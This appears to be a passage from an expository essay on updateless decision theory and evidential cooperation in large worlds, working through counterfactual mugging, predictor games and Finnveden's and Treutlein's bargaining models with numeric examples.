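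Soto shares the feeling that one shouldn't always give in, but doubts that refusing occasionally solves the problem. Bob might have his own idea of a fair arrangement and a policy of punishing anyone who disagrees with it. The best rate of refusal also depends on how many drivers always go straight, which Alice has to estimate from her prior. If the true share is 90%, she loses about 1.36 on average by refusing occasionally, compared with 1 by yielding.

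He also compares updateless agents to gamblers who stake everything on any bet with a positive expected value. They do very well in a few worlds and are ruined in most. More cautious gamblers last longer, and updateful agents might outlast updateless ones for a similar reason. But updateful agents might also lose most of what they have to bullies, and Soto doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

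### How early should the prior be?

In the stories about Omega, the agent's prior matches the problem description. The coin is fair, and the agent gives heads a probability of one half. A real agent has to learn what situation it is in, and its prior includes many other situations.

A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would *not* have paid Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise Omega, who flips a fair coin, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is therefore better only if p is below about 33%. An updateful agent that has met Omega can ignore No-mega, unless No-mega might also be around, but an updateless agent must still count the worlds in which it would have met No-mega instead.

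Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) turns this into a general worry about learning. Suppose an agent's prior gave it a 50% chance of living on Earth and a 50% chance of living in Lizard World, where lizards greatly reward anyone whose policy is to behave updatefully everywhere else. The agent now lives on Earth and has never seen such a lizard. If the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, the agent will never pay Omega. Even if Lizard World had a prior probability of one in a million, a reward of about $5 billion would be enough.

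The agent can still learn ordinary things, as it did with the urn. It runs into trouble when its prior links its behaviour here to rewards elsewhere, because it can't discard that link without updating.

Demski also imagines Omega returning every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have come every week with $10,000. If paying was right the first time, it is right every time, since each payment still has an expected value of $4,950 under the prior. After two years, the agent has paid $10,400 for the sake of a world it has always known isn't real.

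A defender of updatelessness can say that the agent departs from what looks best on Earth only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that a reason found in the prior is only as good as the prior. An agent can also doubt which prior it ought to use. Suppose it has narrowed the choice to two, and acting on an even mixture of them would be catastrophic according to the right one. The agent should then find out which prior is right and use that one.

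Demski considers having the agent update on every fact after some delay. The agent would pay Omega for a while and then stop. But it would know that it was going to stop, and would have an incentive to change itself so that it kept paying. Demski offers this remedy mainly to show how much an updateless agent may fail to learn, and doesn't insist that a rational agent must learn this way.

Alice has the same difficulty deciding how far back to go. An earlier prior preserves more of her correlation with Bob, but it also gives more weight to worlds like the lizards'.

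### Being updateless about arithmetic

Omega can also use a digit of pi instead of a coin. Suppose the agent has no idea whether the trillionth digit is even or odd. Omega will ask for $100 if the digit is odd and, if it is even, reward agents who would have paid. By the agent's prior, the policy of paying is again worth $4,950. An agent that then computes the digit, finds that it is odd and refuses to pay has abandoned that policy, just like someone who refuses after looking at the coin.

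Soto uses this case to show what the agent would lose by never relying on the digit. Knowing some mathematics is useful in all sorts of situations, many of which the agent can't foresee. If it could foresee them all, it could plan to give the right answer if a quiz host asks about the digit, and to ignore the digit if Omega asks for money.

The agent can't be updateless about all of mathematics either, since it has to take some results as settled to calculate which policy is best, and it isn't obvious which results those should be. This choice also affects cooperation between agents like Kollin's, who imperfectly follow the same ideal policy. They lose more of their correlation as they treat more of their own reasoning as settled.

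### Hypotheses nobody had thought of

A prior can also leave something out. Macé and colleagues consider an agent that discovers a possibility it had never conceived of. A "closed-minded" updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. An "open-minded" one asks what prior it should have started with had it known of this possibility, and follows the policy that is best by that prior.

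In another version of Chicken, Alice faces a perfect predictor, which goes straight if it foresees that she will yield and swerves if it foresees that she won't. Alice therefore plans never to yield and expects a payoff of 0. Then she sees the predictor go straight, and considers for the first time that it might be "crazy", meaning that it goes straight whatever she does.

Let c be the probability that she should have given this at the start. Going straight is worth −10c and yielding is worth −1, so she should yield if c is above one tenth:

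| Alice's response | Ordinary predictor | Crazy predictor | Average if c = 0.05 | Average if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Yield | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An open-minded Alice doesn't yield just because she can see a crash coming. If c is 0.05, she keeps going straight. An updateful Alice would yield in both cases.

However, an ordinary predictor can take advantage of her. If it knows that she'll yield once she has thought of crazy predictors, it can go straight to make her think of them. She then loses 1 to a predictor that would otherwise have swerved. Macé and colleagues describe a variant of the policy in which she doesn't change her plan in such cases. With c at 0.5, this protects her from the ordinary predictor, but her average loss is 5 instead of 1. They prefer the exploitable version, and on these numbers they are clearly right.

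They leave open how Alice should arrive at c. One suggestion in the literature is that an agent who becomes aware of something new should keep the ratios between its old probabilities unchanged, but critics reply that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Alice might instead think about what kinds of processes produce drivers, and how many of those drivers would be crazy.

What she sees also affects which hypotheses she thinks of. She thought of crazy predictors because she seemed to be facing one. She could equally have wondered whether her eyes were deceiving her and the predictor had really swerved. So an observation can change her policy by bringing one hypothesis to mind rather than another, even if she never updates on it in the usual way.

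Revising the prior when the agent thinks of something new also doesn't help with Lizard World, because Demski's agent had considered the lizards from the beginning. In a comment on his essay, one of the people behind the original proposal said that the proposal was also meant to let philosophical reflection change the prior. The agent might then decide that it had given Lizard World too much weight. But it would need a principle for distinguishing an unreasonable prior from one that has merely become inconvenient, and nobody has supplied one.

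An open-minded agent might even prefer to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues mention that others may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. Agents in a race to commit would then gain by giving up the repair that open-mindedness provides.

### One decision instead of many

All the calculations in favour of updateless policies average over possible worlds, weighting each by its prior probability. A familiar argument for choosing by such averages is that an agent who doesn't will make inconsistent choices. For example, it might pay to swap one thing for another and later pay to swap back.

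An updateless agent in effect makes a single decision, the choice of a policy that determines everything else it does, so it has no other decision that could conflict with this one. One objection is therefore that updatelessness needs expected utility to recommend anything, but removes much of the support for it.

Suppose an agent facing counterfactual mugging ranks policies by their worst outcome. Paying Omega can leave it $100 down, while refusing can't cause a loss, so it refuses. A policy of paying gains $4,950 on average, but the agent doesn't rank policies by their average outcome. It never regrets or reverses its choice, and no series of trades can drain its money.

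The objection means that someone who pays Omega needs a reason to rank policies by their expected utility, in addition to a reason not to update. It doesn't show that expected utility is wrong for such an agent. There are other arguments for it, which concern how an agent should rank all the options it might have, including ones it will never face. The objection also doesn't defend the updateful agents who accepted Dutch books, since a policy that loses money in every possible world is bad by any sensible ranking.

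## What changes for cooperation between distant agents?

The postal worker could spoil Hofstadter's game because he had spent years watching how the players behaved. We can't watch people who live so far away that their light will never reach us. Oesterheld, who argued that lack of knowledge is evidential power, was mainly interested in such people. The universe is probably vast, and some of its other inhabitants probably think about problems like Hofstadter's much as we do.

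He called the resulting idea multiverse-wide superrationality, though it is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). An agent that helps value systems other than its own gains evidence that similar agents elsewhere, with other values, do the same and so help the agent's own values.

In one of his examples, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with hardly any left. It can remove a little more, which it values at 1, or build a society full of art, science and happy lives, which distant agents who care about such things value at 100. One of those distant agents cares mostly about art. Her world has plenty of art and a great deal of suffering, which she could easily reduce. If the two reason alike, the first agent's decision to help is evidence that the second helps too, although neither will ever find out what the other did.

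This gives an agent a reason to help only if it cares about what happens in places it can't affect. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, many ethical theories give distant suffering the same weight as suffering nearby.

An updateful agent still has some evidence about its distant counterparts. It knows its own values and may treat them as evidence of what similar agents value. It has also seen how people around it treat those who want different things, which is some evidence of how similar people behave elsewhere.

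### A deal between two agents

Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* works out when agents in different positions can both expect to gain from cooperating. It starts with a lopsided version of the dollar dilemma. Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount he likes. Each thinks that following a deal makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If the deal has Bob send x dollars, Alice gains on average when 0.5x is more than $1, and Bob gains when 0.5 × $5 is more than x. So both gain on average if x is between $2 and $2.50. Finnveden thinks the most natural choice may be $2.33, where each expects to gain about 17 cents.

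To generalise this, write cAB for the influence Alice believes she has over Bob, and cBA for the influence Bob believes he has over Alice. (These are the d of earlier sections, with labels.) Alice's part of the deal costs her lA and gives Bob gB. Bob's part costs him lB and gives Alice gA. Both expect to gain if

cAB × gA > lA

cBA × gB > lB

Suppose Bob can do more or less of his part, changing lB and gA in the same proportion. Multiplying the two conditions together makes that proportion cancel, and leaves

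(cAB × cBA) × (gA × gB)/(lA × lB) > 1

Some amount of help from Bob satisfies both of them if and only if this holds. In the lopsided dilemma, the left-hand side is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25.

Now suppose Alice cares only about the number of paperclips, and Bob only about the number of staples. Alice can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1, while Bob pays $6 for either. So Alice can give up one paperclip to make six staples, and Bob can give up one staple to make one paperclip. If each has an influence of only 0.1 over the other, the left-hand side is 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. Alice would want Bob to make more than ten paperclips for each one she gave up, but he would make fewer than 0.6.

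### A deal between two groups

Alice and Bob do much better if each belongs to a large group. Suppose the universe contains nA "clippers" in Alice's position and nB "staplers" in Bob's. Each agent has an influence of 0.2 over every other member of its own group and 0.1 over every member of the other group.

What Alice does with her own money now hardly matters, even to her. If she makes staples, the main cost is that other clippers are more likely to make staples too. The main benefit is that staplers are more likely to make paperclips. With cAA and cBB for influence within each group, the conditions become

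nB × cAB × gA > nA × cAA × lA

nA × cBA × gB > nB × cBB × lB

Multiplying them together again, the group sizes cancel:

(cAB × cBA)/(cAA × cBB) × (gA × gB)/(lA × lB) > 1

For the clippers and staplers this is 0.01/0.04 × 6 = 1.5, so they can trade. If the groups are the same size, the clippers need more than two paperclips for each one they give up, and the staplers will make as many as three.

A lone Alice is certain to bear her cost but has little influence on whether she gets anything back. In a large group, the cost also depends on her influence over others, so weak influence reduces both the expected cost and the expected benefit. With the same figures, and counting Alice's certain loss in her own world, a deal first becomes possible when each group has 18 members.

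### What Alice can learn without ending the deal

In the $1-for-$3 dilemma, Alice stopped paying once she had seen two cooperators. The loss of influence that stopped her there needn't matter between large groups. As Finnveden notes, the inequality depends on the ratio between Alice's influence over staplers and her influence over other clippers. Here is what happens if learning something halves one or both, while Bob's figures stay the same and the staplers will still make up to three paperclips:

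| Alice's influence | Paperclips the clippers need for each one given up | Left-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | More than 2 | 1.5 |
| Halved over both groups | More than 2 | 1.5 |
| Halved over staplers only | More than 4 | 0.75 |
| Halved over clippers only | More than 1 | 3 |

So updating ends the deal only if it weakens Alice's links to strangers sufficiently more than it weakens her links to agents who share her values. That depends on whom she learns about.

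Suppose an agent's willingness to cooperate is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts with variances of 1, 1 and 8. All agents share the first part, only agents with the same values share the second, and the third is unique to each agent. Alice's willingness then has a covariance of 2 with another clipper's and 1 with a stapler's. Dividing these by the total variance of 10 gives Finnveden's influences, 0.2 and 0.1.

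If Alice first sees how willing four other clippers are, her covariance with the remaining clippers falls from 2 to 1, and her covariance with staplers falls from 1 to 0.5. Both halve, so their ratio is unchanged and she can still trade. Seeing the four clippers gives her evidence about staplers only through what clippers have in common, and her own choice could be evidence about staplers only in the same way.

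If she sees four staplers instead, her covariance with the remaining staplers again falls to 0.5, but her covariance with other clippers falls only to 1.75. Her influence over staplers is now 29% of her influence over clippers, down from 50%. The left-hand side drops to about 0.86, so the deal no longer goes ahead.

An updateful agent who has met only people who share its values could therefore keep its reason to trade, while one who has met many people with other values, as most people have, might lose it. An updateless Alice keeps the ratio from her prior in either case, as long as her response to what she has seen is as good evidence about the others as an uninformed choice would be.

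Updating on her own values can also prevent Alice from trading with Bob, even if her influence over everyone stays the same. The group sizes cancel only if both sides agree about them, and Finnveden points out that the sides may disagree if each updates on its own existence. Suppose clippers are equally likely to make up two thirds or one third of these agents, and the rest are staplers. Before updating, the two groups have the same expected size. But if Alice treats being a clipper as evidence that clippers are common, she expects five clippers for every four staplers. Bob expects the reverse. This multiplies each side's expected benefit relative to its cost by 0.8, so the left-hand side becomes 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.96, and they can't trade.

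Alice double-counts the fact that she is a clipper, which is the mistake Christiano found in the calculator bet. An updateless Alice who still cares only about paperclips uses the equal numbers from the prior, and so she trades.

### Do agents resemble mainly those who share their values?

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that ECL should change what humans or early AIs do, and thinks the same is probably true of advanced AIs. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't.

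This directly affects the ratio in Finnveden's inequality. If agents on both sides have ten times as much influence over their own group as over the other, the first fraction is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The product of the gains would then have to be more than 100 times the product of the losses. That would happen if each side could give the other slightly more than ten units for every one it gave up. The clippers and staplers fall far short of this. Oesterheld's agent, which gives up 1 to provide 100, could still trade with an equally efficient partner if each had more than a hundredth as much influence over the other's group as over its own. The argument therefore rules out many deals, but not all of them unless the link to strangers is close to zero.

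Jim adds a practical difficulty in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, an essay on whether ECL should change which causes people work on. He argues that when a person's choices are evidence about other agents' choices, those agents either roughly share the person's values or have values that are very hard to predict. In his view, trade with the first group is pointless, and trade with the second is impossible or very difficult because nobody knows what those agents want.

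Finnveden had already given the best reply to DiGiovanni. The clippers and staplers can correlate in their choice of a procedure without correlating in their choice between paperclips and staples. One such procedure is to look for a joint plan that each participant expects to benefit from, that divides the gains fairly and that others are likely to find too, and then to do one's own part of it. The argument for following this procedure doesn't depend on paperclips or anything else about Alice's situation, so if Alice finds it persuasive, that seems to be good evidence that Bob does too. Oesterheld also expects agents with different values to correlate in whether they cooperate, even though they would cooperate in different ways.

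This is a strong reply as long as everyone faces the same choice. Finnveden gives a case where they don't. Alice and Bob each have a button. Alice's takes $1 from her and $1 from Carol and gives Bob $3, and Bob's does the same with the roles of Alice and Bob swapped. If both press, Alice and Bob gain $2 each and Carol loses $2. Carol also has a button, which costs her $1 and gives each of the others $1. If all three press, their total gain is $3, so no later transfers can leave Alice and Bob with $2 each and Carol no worse off than if nobody had pressed. Alice and Bob would do better with a procedure that leaves Carol out, while Carol would prefer that nobody cooperated.

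Values and circumstances can therefore affect which procedure an agent finds attractive, which weakens the link the reply relies on. The reply also works only if agents carry out the plan once they find it. A clipper that accepts the abstract argument still has to make staples, and staplers don't share its reasons for backing out.

### How much is left to gain

Even if a deal is still possible despite such doubts, the agents may gain little from it. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats ECL as a bargaining problem between agents of different "types", where a type consists of an agent's values and circumstances. Each agent knows its own type and assigns probabilities to other agents' types given that knowledge, so the model is updateful about the agent's own values. It also assumes that agents can commit to a compromise, or will never learn enough to want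 to change it.

Suppose there are two equally common-seeming types, in the sense that the prior gives each a probability of one half. Each agent can divide its resources between the two sets of values, and the benefit to each set grows with the square root of what the agent spends on it. Let p be an agent's probability, after updating on its own type, that another agent has the other type. With many agents, and p the same for both types, the fair compromise gives each type an expected benefit proportional to √((1 − p)² + p²), compared with 1 − p if everyone spends only on their own values:

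| Probability that another agent has the other values | Share spent on the other values | Gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

When p is low, an agent expects little benefit from the other type's help, and each type also gives less. The gain therefore falls roughly with the square of p, which Treutlein calls a "double decrease" after earlier work by Stuart Armstrong. If benefits grow with the logarithm of spending instead, the gain falls more slowly.

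The same table also covers doubts like DiGiovanni's. Treutlein shows that when there are many agents, thinking that another agent is too dissimilar to cooperate has the same effect as giving its type less weight. Suppose the two types are equally common, and Alice thinks that everyone who shares her values reasons as she does but only a third of the others do. Then a quarter of the agents who reason as she does have the other values. If agents with the other values think the same about their own side and hers, the gain drops from 41% to 5%.

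Having many agents helps here too. In one of Treutlein's examples, there are two types of agent, and each agent can produce either 2 units of value for each type or 3 for its own type and 0 for the other. Any other agent is equally likely to be of either type, and agents of the same type always act alike. With only one other agent, producing for both types is worth at most 4, while producing only for one's own type is worth 4.5 on average. With ten others, producing for both is worth 22 and producing only for one's own is worth 18 on average, if the two types also act like each other.

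Treutlein calls the outcome of such reasoning a "dependency equilibrium", a concept he takes from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. It is a shared set of beliefs about what everyone will do, in which any act an agent might perform has the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. If the agents' choices are independent, the only such equilibria are the ordinary ones in which each type serves itself. But if correlated beliefs are allowed, any combination of definite acts that leaves every type at least as well off as an ordinary equilibrium can be a dependency equilibrium. Alice therefore can't work out from evidential reasoning alone whether to expect a deal, or which one. The answer depends on the beliefs she reasons from, and Treutlein thinks she can't completely settle those before she starts choosing, because the others are trying to work out what she will do.

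### Setting one's own values aside

Treutlein also asks whether agents should update on their own type at all. So far, an updateless Alice has ignored what her values suggest about how common clippers are, but she has still judged policies by how many paperclips they produce. She could go further and choose a policy as if she didn't yet know whether she would care about paperclips or staples.

Bob could do the same, and both would then be choosing from the same position. Alice's choice would be as good evidence about what staplers choose as about what other clippers choose. The first fraction in Finnveden's inequality would be 1, which would raise the left-hand side from 1.5 to 6. DiGiovanni's argument would be much weaker against such agents, because they choose their policy before they have values that could differ.

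It is strange to ask a clipper to set her values aside and make staples because she might have wanted them. But she has a better reason to do it than the agent who pays Omega after tails, because in a large universe the staplers exist and can make paperclips in return. They do so only if they also set their values aside or are persuaded to cooperate in some other way. If Bob looks at his values first, Alice's policy may again be poor evidence about his.

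An agent that sets its values aside also has to decide what to maximise. *Geometric UDT* raises a related puzzle about updateless agents that have to learn what to value, since such learning sounds like updating. The agent might average over the values it could turn out to have, but it would then need an exchange rate between paperclips and staples. If the groups are the same size and one paperclip counts for as much as one staple, then under the best policy the clippers make only staples. The staplers can make either, so the clippers get no more paperclips than they would have without a deal, and perhaps none. If a paperclip counts for as much as seven staples, everyone should make paperclips. Finnveden's inequality avoids this problem because it compares each group's gains only with that group's own losses.

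Treutlein has a similar objection to choosing a compromise by putting everyone's utilities on a common scale and adding them up. He shows that all the agents must maximise the same weighted sum of utilities to reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making somebody else worse off. But a standard way of setting the weights can leave some agents worse off than if they had never cooperated. He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would have had without a deal. Changing the units in which one party measures its gains multiplies every product by the same number, so it doesn't affect which outcome is chosen. Distant agents don't actually bargain, but Treutlein thinks that many of them might independently arrive at a solution this simple.

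If policies are ranked by a product of gains, then in Finnveden's example of two groups, with equal numbers and budgets and the original influences, the staplers spend all their money on paperclips and the clippers spend five twelfths of theirs on staples. The clippers get 2.4 paperclips for each one they give up, which is within the range that benefits both groups. An agent that had set its values aside could adopt this policy too, but it would then be ranking policies by that product instead of by expected utility. It would therefore have given up another part of EDT besides updating.
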